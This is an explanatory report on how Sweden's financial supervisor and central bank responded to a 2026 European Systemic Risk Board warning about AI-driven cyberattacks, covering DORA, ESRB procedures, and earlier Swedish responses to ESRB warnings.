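# How Sweden's Finansinspektionen and Riksbank responded to the European Systemic Risk Board's July 2026 warning on AI

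## The authorities involved and the powers they have

On 7 July 2026 the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, published a formal warning, *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026), that advanced AI models raise the risk of cyberattacks able to disrupt the EU financial system. The same day, Sweden's financial supervisor, Finansinspektionen (FI), and its central bank, the Riksbank, issued a joint statement, FI's *ESRB warns of vulnerabilities in the financial system*, calling on Swedish financial institutions to prioritise managing that risk. In the following months, FI inspected firms and reported its first findings, and the Riksbank worked on crisis planning for the whole sector.

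The warning gave Swedish banks no new legal duties, because the ESRB does not supervise individual firms and its warnings are not binding. Swedish financial firms' IT security duties come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025 and which FI enforces. The warning's effect on banks therefore depends on how FI and the Riksbank use their existing powers.

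### Flaws, patches and systemic risk

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system, process or control that somebody can exploit, often a flaw in software. An exploit is a tool or technique for using the flaw to break in, alter something or cause disruption, and a patch is an update that removes the flaw. The ESRB uses "weaponisation" to mean preparing an exploit so that attackers can use it systematically or at scale.

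Defenders normally have some time, called the time buffer, to patch a vulnerability between its discovery and its use in attacks. Security researchers who find a flaw often give the software's maker a fixed period, usually 90 days, to repair it before they publish. A bank's staff then need to test the patch before they install it, because a bad patch can take down the system it was meant to protect. The ESRB is worried about frontier AI models, which it defines as advanced general-purpose models able to materially affect cyberattack or cyberdefence. Such models can write in minutes or hours an exploit that took human experts days or weeks.

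Besides timely patching, a firm's defences include operational resilience, which is its ability to keep important services running, or restore them, when its systems are disrupted.

A cyber break-in at one bank becomes a systemic risk when the disruption can spread through the financial system and harm the wider economy. Finansinspektionen's memo *Cyberhot och finansiell stabilitet* (2021) ("Cyber threats and financial stability") explains why this concerns the state. A firm has good reason to protect itself but little reason to pay to prevent the harm its failure would do to others, so firms may spend too little on security if left to themselves. Shared software and suppliers make this worse, since an incident can arise within seconds and hit most of the sector at once.

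FI acknowledged in the same memo that no attack had yet threatened the financial system and that experts disagreed about whether one could. A Bank of England study that FI cited found it unlikely that a single attack by private actors could cause a systemic crisis. According to the study, only states had the capacity to cause one, and disrupting finance was not their main aim. The International Monetary Fund was more pessimistic. The study's conclusion depends on serious attacks remaining difficult and expensive, an assumption the ESRB disputed five years later.

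### How FI and the Riksbank divide the work

Finansinspektionen (FI) licenses and inspects banks, insurers, fund managers, payment firms and marketplaces, and can sanction them. The Riksbank oversees payment systems and analyses financial stability, but it has no general supervisory power over banks and insurers. The two made a joint appeal to the sector in July 2026, and FI is the one that can follow it up by inspecting a bank's IT security.

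The Riksbank's role matters more for the payment systems through which banks send each other money, because DORA governs the banks but not the operators of those systems. In recital 104 of DORA, the EU legislators wrote that attacks on payment systems can cause severe disruption, and they invited member states to draw on DORA's requirements in national rules until the EU has a common regime.

The Riksbank has direct power over firms in one area, threat-led penetration testing, which is an authorised simulated attack on a firm's live systems, modelled on real attackers. The Swedish act that supplements DORA is *Lag med kompletterande bestämmelser till EU:s förordning om digital operativ motståndskraft* (2024), published in the official statute book, Svensk författningssamling. Under its second chapter, FI decides which firms must undergo these tests and how often, while the Riksbank monitors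 and coordinates the tests and issues the certificate at the end. The Riksbank can order a firm to provide the information it needs for this work, under threat of a fine. Each authority must normally consult the other before making a decision, but the Riksbank may proceed alone if consultation would needlessly delay a test.

The act also requires FI to inform the Riksbank of major IT incidents at financial firms, so the Riksbank learns of a serious attack even when it has no power to act against the firm. The two authorities also meet with the National Debt Office and the Ministry of Finance in the Financial Stability Council. FI noted in 2021 that the council already discussed cyber risk regularly.

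### Who votes at the ESRB

The ESRB's legal basis is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010). Article 3 gives the ESRB the task of identifying systemic risks, issuing warnings when it considers those risks significant, and issuing recommendations for remedial action. A General Board with 37 votes makes its decisions. Each of the 27 member states has one vote. The other ten belong to the president and vice-president of the European Central Bank (ECB), the European Commission, the heads of the three European Supervisory Authorities (for banking, for insurance and pensions, and for securities markets) and the leaders of two advisory committees.

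By default, a country's vote goes to the governor of its central bank. Article 6 lets a country give the vote to another body if that body is the "designated authority", which controls tools against systemic risk such as extra capital buffers, and also has the leading role in financial stability within its field. Sweden has given its vote to FI, according to Finansinspektionen's *European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB)*. The Riksbank is also a member, but under the same article it has no vote. Finland follows the default. The ESRB's 2025 membership list has the governor of Finland's central bank as the voting member and the head of its supervisor as a non-voting one.

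Article 7 requires FI, as a voting member, to act solely in the interest of the Union as a whole and forbids it to take instructions from any government, including Sweden's. Outsiders cannot check how FI voted on the AI warning, because the meetings are confidential and any account the board publishes must not identify individual members.

The General Board can adopt a warning by a simple majority of the voting members present, provided two-thirds of all voting members attend. Publishing the warning requires two-thirds of the votes cast. Before publication, the board must inform the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, early enough for it to react. It must also give advance notice to the addressees, who have the right to publish a reply. The board adopted the AI warning on 25 June 2026 and published it twelve days later, so at least two-thirds of the votes cast were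 in favour of publication.

### Warnings and recommendations

Under Article 16, the ESRB issues a warning when it identifies a significant risk, and may also recommend how to address it. It can send warnings and recommendations to the Union, member states, national supervisors and several other public bodies, but not to private firms. A bank therefore learns what the ESRB expects of it through its supervisor.

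Unlike a warning, a recommendation requires formal follow-up. It must be adopted by a two-thirds majority and contain a timetable for the response. Article 17 then obliges each addressee to report its actions to the European Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the ESRB, and to justify any inaction. If the ESRB finds the justification inadequate, no fine follows, but the ESRB informs the Parliament and the Council. If the recommendation is public, the Parliament may also invite the ESRB's chair to present that finding.

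An addressee of a warning does not have to explain its response, so FI could have taken no action on the AI warning without giving a reason. The only follow-up the regulation provides for is by the ESRB itself, which Article 3 tasks with monitoring the response to both warnings and recommendations.

The ESRB adopted the AI warning as one "of a general nature" and set no deadline for national supervisors. It called on authorities to reflect the risk in their supervision within their existing mandates, and pointed to DORA as the framework for doing so.

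### What DORA requires

DORA applies to twenty categories of financial firm, including banks, insurers, payment institutions, fund managers, trading venues and crypto-asset companies. Its requirements depend on a firm's size and risk, with lighter duties for the smallest firms. For example, DORA would apply to a mid-sized Swedish bank whose mobile app runs on another company's software and on servers rented from a cloud provider.

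Under Article 5 of DORA, a bank's directors bear ultimate responsibility for IT risk. They approve the strategy, set the budget, and must keep their knowledge current through regular training. If they refuse the IT department money to replace the ageing server behind the bank's app, and the server later fails, they cannot shift the blame to the head of IT.

Articles 6 to 14 cover the daily management of IT risk. The bank must keep an inventory of its systems and the links between them, monitor for anomalies, build its network so that staff can instantly disconnect parts of it, maintain backups, and test its continuity plans at least once a year. When the maker of the app's software releases a patch, the bank's staff can use the inventory to find which machines need it.

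Article 9 requires firms to have "appropriate and comprehensive documented policies for patches and updates" but sets no deadline for installing them. A monthly patching schedule may have been appropriate when attackers needed weeks to write an exploit, but may not be when they need an hour. Article 13 also requires all but the smallest firms to follow technological developments continuously and understand what they mean for security. This open wording is probably the main way a non-binding warning can gain practical force, because it lets FI expect more of firms as the threat grows without a change in the law. A firm that disagrees can challenge FI's decision in an administrative court.

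Suppose attackers find the flaw first and the app goes down on payday. Articles 17 to 19 require the bank to record the incident and classify it by the number of customers affected, duration, geographical spread, data lost, importance of the services hit and cost. If the incident counts as major, the bank must send FI a first notification, then an intermediate report, and a final report once it has found the cause. It must also tell its customers without undue delay if the incident affects their financial interests. A government ordinance, Svensk författningssamling's *Förordning med kompletterande bestämmelser till EU:s förordning om digital operativ motståndskraft* (2024), lets FI issue rules on how firms file these reports.

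Reporting rules are weaker for cyber threats that have not yet caused an incident. The bank must log a significant threat, but it may choose whether to tell FI. FI may therefore hear of a danger only after it has done damage, which is awkward when the concern is that the time before an attack is shrinking. The Commission must review the voluntary nature of these notifications by January 2028.

Articles 24 to 27 cover testing. Every year the bank must test all systems that support its critical or important functions, for instance by having specialists scan the app for known flaws. Firms that FI selects must also undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years, in which hired attackers might try to get from the public app to the bank's payment records. FI can order a firm to test more often, which matters because AI can change a lot in three years.

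Articles 28 to 30 cover the bank's suppliers. The bank remains responsible for the app even if the cloud provider it rents servers from fails. It must keep a register of all its IT contracts and have a plan for moving critical or important functions to another supplier. Contracts for those functions must give both the bank and FI the right to inspect the supplier, and must require the supplier to take part in the bank's penetration tests.

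A large cloud company may serve hundreds of banks across Europe, and no single customer or national supervisor has much leverage over it. Under Articles 31 to 42, the three European Supervisory Authorities therefore designate certain providers as critical for the EU financial sector, and one of the Authorities becomes each provider's Lead Overseer. The Lead Overseer can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes, including to how the provider rolls out patches. A provider that obstructs this work faces daily penalty payments of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months.

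A critical provider may reject a recommendation if it explains why within 60 days. As a last resort, national supervisors can then order financial firms to suspend the service or end the contract, which would be a drastic step for a bank whose app runs on it. FI has little freedom to act alone, because once the yearly oversight plan is in place, national authorities may take measures concerning a critical provider only in agreement with the Lead Overseer.

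AI developers mostly fall outside this scheme. DORA covers a developer that sells IT services to financial firms, but it gives FI no power over a developer whose model a criminal has used to attack a bank.

### FI's powers of enforcement

The act in Svensk författningssamling lets FI check whether firms comply. FI can demand documents and information from any person or company, summon people for questioning and, where necessary, carry out an examination on a firm's premises. It can attach a conditional fine to a demand for information, and the recipient has to pay the fine only after failing to comply.

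The penalties for breaking DORA depend on the type of firm. The act itself sets them for seven types, mostly small or specialised: crypto-asset service providers, issuers of asset-referenced tokens (crypto-assets whose value follows that of other assets), pension foundations, administrators of critical benchmarks, crowdfunding providers, trade repositories and a state-backed ship mortgage institution. FI can formally reprimand most of them or order them to correct a breach. For a serious breach by a crypto, benchmark or crowdfunding firm, it can issue a warning or withdraw the licence. FI can add a fine to a reprimand or warning, up to the equivalent of €1 million, 10% of annual turnover or three times the profit from the breach, whichever is highest. It can also seek to fine directors or bar them for three to ten years, but only if the breach is serious and the director caused it intentionally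 or through gross negligence.

Those ceilings do not apply to banks and insurers, whose penalties are set out in the laws that govern their own business. The government's *Prop. 2024/25:44*, which proposed the new act, also proposed changes to several of those laws. Article 50 of DORA requires every supervisor to have at least the power to order a firm to stop a breach, impose financial measures, publicly name the offender and, subject to national law, act against the individual directors responsible.

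FI can impose these sanctions only for a breach of the law, so it cannot punish a bank for ignoring the ESRB's warning or the joint statement of July 2026. It would have to show that the bank's patching policy, its testing or its board's oversight fell short of DORA's requirements. The warning would serve at most as evidence of what the bank should have known.

### Outside the banking union

The ECB directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area as part of the banking union. EU countries outside the euro may join the union, as EU Monitor notes, but Sweden, which has kept the krona, has not. Under Article 46 of DORA, the ECB enforces the regulation for the banks it supervises directly, and national authorities enforce it for all others. FI therefore enforces it for Swedish parent banks of any size. A Swedish bank's subsidiary in a euro country can still come under the ECB, so one group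 may have to satisfy both supervisors on the same question.

The ECB had told the banks it supervises directly to draw up action plans against AI-driven cyber threats by 31 October, and the ESRB cited this request as an example in its July 2026 warning. The deadline did not apply to Swedish parent banks, so it was up to FI to decide what to demand of them and by when.

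## What Sweden did with earlier ESRB warnings, 2016 to 2022

In 2016 the ESRB warned Sweden about housing and household debt, and in 2019 it followed up with a recommendation. In 2021 it adopted a recommendation on coordinating the response to cyber incidents, and in 2022 it adopted a general warning about the EU financial system. Swedish authorities publicly agreed with the ESRB on housing, but most of their measures were already in place or already their own policy. The ESRB also wanted changes to tax and housing policy, which neither FI nor the Riksbank had the power to make.

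### The 2016 warning on housing and debt

On 22 September 2016 the ESRB adopted warnings to eight EU countries about their housing markets. The warning to Sweden, *Europeiska systemrisknämndens varning av den 22 september 2016* (2016), concerned high and growing household debt and fast-rising house prices that appeared overvalued. Households that took out new mortgages in 2015 owed on average four times their annual disposable income, and some owed seven times. If unemployment rose or house prices fell, some of these households might default. Others might cut spending to keep up their payments, which would hurt the rest of the economy. These problems could also spread to other Nordic and Baltic countries, whose banks have close links with Sweden's.

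The ESRB called Swedish banks well capitalised and profitable, and stress tests suggested they could cope with a severe downturn. It attributed much of the problem to matters outside a bank supervisor's control, such as tax deductions for mortgage interest, a tightly regulated rental market and restrictive building rules.

Sweden already had two rules aimed at borrowers. Since 2010, new mortgages had been capped at 85% of the home's value. According to European Sources Online, an amortisation law took effect in June 2016, three months before the warning, requiring borrowers to repay part of the principal each year as well as the interest. The ESRB considered both rules appropriate but possibly insufficient. They applied only to new loans and would take a long time to reduce total debt.

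The Swedish government (2016) replied on 21 November that it shared the ESRB's concern. It listed the measures already in place, said it was too early to judge the amortisation rule, and promised to monitor whether Sweden needed more. It mentioned ongoing work to support construction and speed up planning but did not commit to any new rule for banks or borrowers. In the Riksbank's *The ESRB warns Sweden re vulnerabilities in the residential real estate sector*, Governor Stefan Ingves called the warning "well in line with the Riksbank's view".

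The main new measure after the warning was a tougher amortisation rule. According to the *Recommendation of the European Systemic Risk Board of 27 June 2019* (2019), the 2016 rule required borrowers to repay at least 2% of the loan a year if the loan exceeded 70% of the home's value, and 1% if it was between 50% and 70%. The tougher version added one percentage point for anyone borrowing more than 4.5 times their income. For example, a household with an income of SEK 600,000 that borrowed SEK 3 million to buy a home worth SEK 4 million had to repay SEK 60,000 a year under the 2016 rule and SEK 90,000 under the tougher one. The recommendation dates the change to 2017 and a later ESRB report dates it to 2018, probably because FI adopted the rule in 2017 and it took effect in 2018.

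The timing fits the idea that the warning prompted the tougher rule, but FI had its own reasons for wanting to restrain debt. Finance Sweden, the bankers' association, noted in *The role of macroprudential policy* that FI had suggested capping a household's total debt at 600% of its income and that the government had proposed widening FI's mandate. The warning may have strengthened FI's case, but the government and parliament decided how far FI's powers reached. The debt cap was not introduced, and in 2022 the borrower rules in force were still the 85% loan limit and the two amortisation requirements.

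In 2018 FI also set a floor of 25% for the average risk weight on Swedish mortgages at banks that use their own models to calculate risk. A risk weight determines how much of a loan counts when FI works out how much capital a bank needs, so at 25% a mortgage of SEK 3 million counts as SEK 750,000. The ESRB listed the floor among the measures Sweden had taken since 2016, but the government had already reported a 25% floor in its reply of November 2016. FI's 2018 decision therefore kept the same level and gave it a new basis in EU law.

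### The 2019 recommendation

By June 2019 house prices were no higher than in 2016, but the ESRB still considered houses overvalued, and household debt had grown significantly. The ESRB called Sweden's measures appropriate but only partially sufficient. It recommended that Sweden review the policies that encouraged households to borrow too much, and it named the housing shortage and the deduction for mortgage interest among the causes. It asked the Swedish authorities to monitor household debt closely and to tighten the rules for borrowers or banks if they saw risks growing. Sweden had to report back on monitoring and financial rules every October from 2020 to 2022, and on the wider policies in October 2022.

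The Swedish government (2019) replied in September that it shared the assessment and looked forward to "continuing the dialogue", but it announced no new measure. In Finansinspektionen's *ESRB recommendation to Sweden for vulnerabilities in the residential real estate sector* (2019), Ingves and FI's director general, Erik Thedéen, jointly welcomed the emphasis on structural causes and pointed out that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the European Commission had raised the same issues. The recommendation suited both authorities because its most difficult request was to the government.

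Seven months later, in April 2020, FI suspended the amortisation requirements until August 2021 because of the pandemic. House prices then rose. The IMF, quoted by The Unassuming Economist (2023), listed easier financial regulation among the causes, along with looser monetary policy, government support and demand for larger homes. Prices peaked in March 2022 and had fallen 16% by the end of that year.

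In February 2022 the ESRB announced that its second assessment had rated Sweden "largely compliant" (ESRB 2022). The same press release listed Sweden among the countries where vulnerabilities had persisted despite recent measures.

The final assessment, the ESRB's *Compliance report* (2023), raised Sweden's grade to "fully compliant". Finland and Luxembourg got the same grade, while Denmark was only "partially compliant". Still, Sweden's grade is a poor measure of the recommendation's effect there.

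Half of the grade depended on the wider policies that only the government and parliament could change. The Ministry of Finance reported measures including digital planning documents, legislation to ease mass housing construction, and easier tax terms for people who sell one home and buy another. Some dated back to 2016, three years before the recommendation. The ESRB's list of the changes included no cut in the mortgage interest deduction. Sweden still received full marks, because the assessors considered whether the reforms went in the right direction and would reduce vulnerabilities, not whether they were complete.

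FI declined to tighten the rules for borrowers, arguing that most new borrowers could still pay even if their finances weakened. In its stress tests, about 5% of new borrowers could have expenses greater than their income by the end of 2023, and almost 14% in a harsher scenario. The ESRB graded the inaction "sufficiently explained" and still found Sweden fully compliant overall.

Sweden also received full marks for strengthening banks' capital, mainly because FI decided in June 2022 to raise the countercyclical buffer to 2%. This buffer is extra capital that banks build up in good times so they can absorb losses and keep lending in bad ones. But the buffer was already 2% when the ESRB adopted its recommendation in June 2019. FI had raised it to 2.5% from September that year and later lowered it. The 2022 increase followed FI's own policy of keeping the buffer at 2% in normal times, so it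 seems unlikely to have been a response to the ESRB.

The ESRB's influence on monitoring is easier to trace. Its assessors had criticised FI for collecting some household data too seldom, and had graded its monitoring "largely compliant". FI then carried out a survey between August and October 2022 that matched individual borrowers' loans with their savings at the same bank. It also began to collect data on each existing mortgage instead of relying on banks' totals. The ESRB credited FI with addressing the criticism and raised the grade. FI could make these improvements itself, without new legislation or higher costs for borrowers.

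An old ESRB warning can also help a national supervisor defend a measure it already wants to keep. The warning and the recommendation later did this for FI's 25% floor on mortgage risk weights, which is stricter than the general EU rules. FI has repeatedly extended the floor, and EU bodies give an opinion on such extensions. When FI sought two more years from 31 December 2023, the ESRB cited its own acts of 2016 and 2019 as evidence of continuing problems in the Swedish housing market. FI then notified another two-year extension from 31 December 2025. The *Opinion of the European Banking Authority on RRE measures* asked FI to reassess whether Sweden still needed its existing measures, given a new EU limit on how far banks' own models can reduce their capital requirements.

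### The general warning of September 2022

In September 2022 the ESRB issued its first general warning, ESRB/2022/7, about vulnerabilities in the EU financial system. The war in Ukraine had increased the risks, including the cyber threat across Europe. Like the 2026 AI warning, it named no country, so the Swedish government had no specific finding to answer. The ESRB did not grade any responses, because a warning carries no duty to report.

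The Riksbank published its next financial stability report on 9 November. According to Central Banking's *Riksbank calls for housing and tax reforms to reduce financial risks*, it called on the government to reform tax and housing policy, and on banks to avoid large dividends and share buybacks and deal with their exposure to heavily indebted property companies. The ESRB had similar concerns about commercial property and issued a recommendation on it. But the Riksbank had been calling for action in several policy areas since at least 2016, and it attributed its concern to the rapid rise in inflation and interest rates after many years of low ones. Their agreement about the risks is weak evidence that one institution influenced the other.

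FI had decided to increase the buffer, its main capital decision, three months before the warning. In its report to the ESRB on housing, which was due at the end of October, about a month after the warning, FI defended leaving the borrower rules as they were. It considered tighter rules unnecessary and rejected another general suspension of the amortisation requirements, partly because that would work against the Riksbank's efforts to bring down inflation. The warning apparently did not change FI's plans in either direction.

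This is the closest precedent for the AI warning. It suggests that a general warning has little effect by itself, because an authority that already agrees with it can carry on as before.

### The 2021 recommendation on cyber incidents

The ESRB had more direct influence on how European authorities prepare for cyberattacks. Finextra's *ESAs establish framework to strengthen coordination in case of systemic cyber incidents* recounts that the ESRB adopted Recommendation ESRB/2021/17 on 2 December 2021, after finding that existing crisis arrangements could leave authorities uncoordinated in a major cross-border incident. In such an incident, cybersecurity experts and financial authorities need to take account of each other's decisions. For example, disconnecting a payment system might stop an attack from spreading but would also halt payments through that system.

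The ESRB recommended that the three European Supervisory Authorities gradually build a pan-European systemic cyber incident coordination framework, known as EU-SCICF. National and EU authorities would use it to share information during a major incident, coordinate their decisions and agree on what to tell the public. The ESRB wanted it to be operational by January 2025, when DORA began to apply. It also asked the Commission to consider what further measures the EU needed, and asked each member state to name a main point of contact.

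Sweden named its contact and agreed to the common method for sharing and updating the contact list. The ESRB's *Compliance report on sub-Recommendation A(1), Recommendation B and Recommendation C* (2024) graded 32 of the 34 countries and EU bodies assessed "fully compliant", including Sweden, and the other two, Bulgaria and Cyprus, "largely compliant". The task was easy, since the contact could be a shared mailbox or telephone number, and the grade is little evidence of how well Sweden would handle an attack.

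Even so, this is the clearest case of an ESRB act causing Sweden to do something. Sweden would have had no reason to name a contact for the framework if the ESRB had not proposed it. The request was specific and had a deadline, and complying cost almost nothing, whereas cutting the deduction for mortgage interest would have raised many homeowners' taxes.

Building the framework proved harder. The European Supervisory Authorities submitted their final plan in July 2024. In the ESRB's *Compliance report on sub-recommendation A(1)* (2025), the assessors were "not fully convinced" that the plan and its resources would produce a working system by January 2025. They found that the plan understated the role of national authorities, including in crisis exercises. They wanted tests to begin as soon as the framework started, and called it "unacceptable" to wait for a crisis to find out whether it worked.

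The ESRB's next assessment, its *Summary Compliance report* (2026), describes the situation in December 2025. By then the European authorities had held drills and a workshop but had not yet used the framework in a real incident. The framework lacked a clear legal mandate, and the authorities still had to settle what information they could share and how the framework would fit with other crisis arrangements. The ESRB called for more staff and money, and for exercises aimed at these problems. It published the assessment in June 2026, the same month it adopted the AI warning.

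## What Swedish authorities knew before the warning, 2022 to May 2026

FI and the Riksbank already knew a good deal about the financial sector's weaknesses when they appealed to it in July 2026. In 2022, FI had found that some firms left known security problems unfixed for years. In May 2026, it reported that most firms in its latest review lacked complete plans for recovering from a disruption. The same month, the Riksbank concluded that AI could quickly change the balance between attackers and defenders.

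### FI's 2022 report on digital resilience

On 31 March 2022, five weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the government asked FI for proposals to strengthen the financial sector against cyberattacks. Erik Thedéen, now governor of the Riksbank, led FI at the time. FI replied on 6 May with *Förstärkt digital motståndskraft hos företag i den finansiella sektorn* (2022) ("Strengthened digital resilience at firms in the financial sector").

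FI held that firms were primarily responsible for their own resilience and must pay for a reasonable level of protection themselves. But it had argued in 2021 that a firm may ignore the damage its failure would do to others. FI therefore wanted stricter requirements for the most important firms, much as large banks already had to hold more capital. It also thought that some attacks could be so destabilising that the state would have to help firms with information, exercises and technical protection. In Finansinspektionen's *Increased cyber security in the finance sector is needed*, Thedéen said that Sweden's security was ultimately at stake and "therefore the state must step in".

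FI also acknowledged the limits of its own supervision. It had the staff for only about two cybersecurity reviews a year. Its method was to assess five abilities: identifying risks, protecting systems, detecting attacks, responding to them and recovering afterwards. So far it had examined a few banks on identifying risks and only one on protecting systems. By the time FI finished a second review of the same firm, the results of the first could be out of date.

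These reviews found several shortcomings, which the firms promised to fix. Some did so before FI had finished its review, while others were still working on the same problems several years later. FI thought that some problems were hard to fix, but also that firms might be counting on a long wait before it checked again. None of the reviews had led to a sanction. This matters for the July 2026 appeal because a firm has less reason to act on it if it does not expect anyone to check.

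FI proposed to review considerably more firms each year, including large insurers and the companies that run financial infrastructure. It asked for the power to block a firm from outsourcing critical IT, for instance if too much of the sector would depend on one supplier. It also wanted the government to let the National Defence Radio Establishment, Sweden's signals intelligence agency, help private financial firms. The agency could test security and install a warning system for advanced attacks at public bodies and state-owned companies, but it had no authority to do so at private banks.

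FI also proposed that the state either supervise BankID, the electronic identification that Swedish banks issue, or replace it with a state identification. About 8.3 million people had a BankID, and they used it some 6.3 billion times in 2021, for health care and contracts as well as payments.

FI also pointed out that Sweden had no joint body for managing operational crises at financial firms. In an ordinary financial crisis, the authorities can lend a bank money or guarantee its debts, but these measures don't restore failed computer systems. Denmark already had a forum, run by its central bank, in which authorities and firms coordinated their response to cyberattacks. FI suggested a Swedish equivalent and named the Riksbank, the Civil Contingencies Agency and itself as possible leaders. The government did not put a bill to parliament until spring 2026. The bill gave the task to the Riksbank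 from 1 July that year.

### How financial firms used AI in 2024

In September 2024, FI sent a questionnaire about AI to 278 selected firms, including banks, insurers, fund managers and payment companies. It received 203 replies covering 234 firms, because some corporate groups answered jointly, and put the response rate at 83%. FI published the results that December in *AI-användningen i den svenska finanssektorn* (2024) ("AI use in the Swedish financial sector").

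At 84% of the firms, employees used generative AI (tools such as chatbots that produce text, images or code) at work. They mostly used it to find and summarise information, but also to translate and write. At 41% of the firms, they used it to write code. Fewer firms, 22%, were using or developing their own IT systems with AI built in. Another 46% were running or planning experiments, and 32% had no plans to use AI within a year.

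The 44 firms with AI in use or under development described 83 of their applications in detail. Searching and summarising information was the most common purpose, followed by automating internal processes, learning about customers, and running chatbots and customer support. The firms listed fraud detection as a purpose for 12 applications and cybersecurity for one. The financial firms in this sample were therefore making little use of AI to defend their own systems.

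Only 41% of the firms with AI in production, or about 18 firms, had a formally approved policy for developing and using it. Another 27% planned to write one. A smaller share of all responding firms, 32%, had a policy on employees' use of generative AI at work. FI concluded in *AI increasingly common in the financial sector, but risk management is lagging behind* that firms had adopted AI faster than they had learned to control it. Marie Jesperson, head of FI's Innovation Center, said that firms needed the competence to understand and manage the risks.

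FI had asked firms about the risks of their own AI use, so the answers are little evidence of how well firms could withstand attackers who use AI. Among firms that used or were testing AI, 63% named data quality as a risk or challenge, 54% data protection and 33% cybersecurity. While 42% named risks from third parties, only 2% named concentration risk, which arises when many firms depend on the same few suppliers. A supervisor is better placed to notice this risk, because a firm cannot easily see how many of its competitors use the same supplier.

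According to GRIP's *Swedish FI to embark on mapping AI use in the financial sector*, FI also planned a new mapping of AI uses, risks and likely developments, in which it would ask firms for their views on the EU's AI Act.

### FI's plans for 2026

FI did not treat AI-driven cyberattacks as a separate priority at the start of 2026. In *FI's Supervision Priorities in 2026* (2026), published on 5 February, it said it would keep supervising IT risks and would analyse the data that firms report under DORA to find risks and check compliance. It also planned to keep identifying which activities in the sector were sensitive for national security. The document mentioned AI only as a tool that FI would use to detect patterns of economic crime.

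These plans still gave FI a way to address the new threat. A firm needs much the same basic controls whether a human or an AI model finds a flaw in its software, and DORA already required those controls. FI had also said it must be ready to move resources if something unexpected happened.

### FI's assessment of AI in May 2026

FI published its next stability report on 20 May under a new name, *Finansiell stabilitet och beredskap* (2026), because the report now also covered preparedness for crisis and war. FI judged the Swedish financial system stable. Its main concern about AI was operational risk, the risk of disruption from faulty systems, human error or attacks. According to the English summary, *Financial stability and preparedness* (2026), AI was making these risks more significant and could make the sector's risks "more complex and difficult to assess".

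FI gave the example of Mythos, an AI model from the American company Anthropic that had attracted attention for finding vulnerabilities in IT systems. Attackers could exploit such models, but firms could also use them to protect themselves. Interest had therefore grown in getting access to new models before their general release, so that defenders could look for their own weaknesses first.

FI thought fast technological change and the tense security situation were making IT incidents more likely, but it did not estimate how much of the increase came from AI. It concluded that firms had to fix known vulnerabilities systematically and quickly. It had already discussed the risks of firms' own AI use at greater length in *Stabiliteten i det finansiella systemet* (2025) ("Stability in the financial system").

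FI had better data on incidents than in 2022, when the police estimated that companies reported only a few per cent of computer intrusions. Financial firms had been reporting IT incidents to FI under DORA since January 2025. A considerable share of these incidents involved an outside supplier, but the most common types were failures in firms' own systems and processes. Firms also reported cybersecurity incidents, but FI did not say how many or whether AI had played a part, so its concern about AI rested on what the new models could do rather than on damage they had already caused in Sweden.

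As in 2021, FI worried that firms depended on the same suppliers, now often through complex supply chains. It was also following a large change in the payment system. Bankgirot, which handles payments between banks, was moving its payment flows to new systems during 2026. FI had warned in 2022 that DORA would probably not cover Bankgirot and called for it to face rules at least as strict.

### The review of 50 firms

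The same report gave the results of FI's review of how well 50 firms were following DORA. FI had announced the review in 2025, the first year the regulation applied. Linda Löfgren, head of FI's resilience and preparedness department, said in European Pensions' *FI to examine Swedish financial companies' implementation of DORA* that the sector was highly digitalised, closely interconnected and dependent on trust.

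FI already had reason to expect gaps. Before DORA took effect, it surveyed 49 firms about their preparations, and Vixio's *Swedish Firms Facing Challenges As DORA Implementation Nears, Regulator Finds* reported that payment companies faced more obstacles than banks.

The 50 firms in the new review were banks, insurers, payment institutions and trading platforms. They assessed their own compliance in three questionnaires, which covered risk management in their own IT systems, incident handling, testing and continuity, and risks from suppliers.

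Most firms had the basic structures in place, but Finansinspektionen (FI) found many of them incomplete or poorly documented. It wrote that most of the firms ("flertalet") lacked comprehensive continuity, crisis and recovery plans, which firms use to keep services running during a disruption, assign tasks in an emergency and restore systems afterwards. Most also lacked a complete inventory of their IT assets. FI gave no percentages. The problems were greatest at firms with complex IT systems.

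These gaps become more dangerous if AI shortens the time banks have to patch their systems. Without a complete inventory, a bank's staff must first find out which machines need an urgent patch, and attackers may get in during the search. If an attack succeeds, a bank without a good recovery plan will take longer to restore its services.

Firms had basic arrangements for managing suppliers, but needed to monitor and document contracts better from signing to termination, and to work out what they could do if a supplier's service failed. For example, a bank whose cloud provider goes down might switch to a backup elsewhere or run its most important services in a simpler form.

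The firms graded themselves, and FI chose which ones to include, so the results may not apply to the whole sector. But firms have little reason to invent failings when their supervisor asks about them, so the shortcomings they reported are probably real, and they may have left others out.

FI concluded that the firms' IT risk management was not as proactive as required by DORA, which had applied for 16 months. It told them to prioritise fixing the shortcomings, assign clear responsibilities and regularly verify that their controls worked in practice. It said it might follow up by investigating individual firms. FI therefore had grounds for inspections before the ESRB adopted its warning, and those grounds did not depend on any prediction about AI.

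### The Riksbank's reasoning on AI and cyberattacks

The Riksbank's *Financial Stability Report 2026:1* (2026), which covers developments up to 21 May, discussed how AI might change cyberattacks at greater length than FI's report did. The Riksbank saw AI as adding to a threat that was already growing for political reasons. The war in the Middle East had made American technology companies, many of which supply Swedish financial firms, targets of physical and digital attacks. Pro-Russian activists had also attacked critical infrastructure in several Scandinavian countries, sometimes successfully. Attacks on suppliers or infrastructure could therefore harm Swedish banks even if the banks were not the targets.

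The Riksbank also used Mythos as its main example. It wrote that the model was said to be very good at finding software vulnerabilities and ways to exploit them. Anthropic had held back a commercial release and given selected institutions controlled access so that suppliers of critical software could fix their products first. The Riksbank relied on others' reports and presented no tests of its own.

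Besides Mythos, the Riksbank cited an estimate from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the models' capability had doubled about every seven months over the past six years and that the pace had increased. Doubling at that rate for six years amounts to roughly a thousandfold increase. The estimate is based on the length of software tasks that models can complete, so it only indirectly measures their skill at breaking into banks. Still, both tasks involve understanding and writing code, and banks that prepare only for today's models may soon be unprepared.

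The Riksbank concluded from this that new technology could quickly shift the balance between defenders and attackers, and that security staff might struggle to keep up with AI-assisted attacks. It called on firms to assess future risks and act before problems arose, and said that those that had not yet adapted their cybersecurity programmes to AI needed to increase their capacity and resources quickly. Swedish and foreign authorities were already talking closely with financial firms about whether their protection was adequate.

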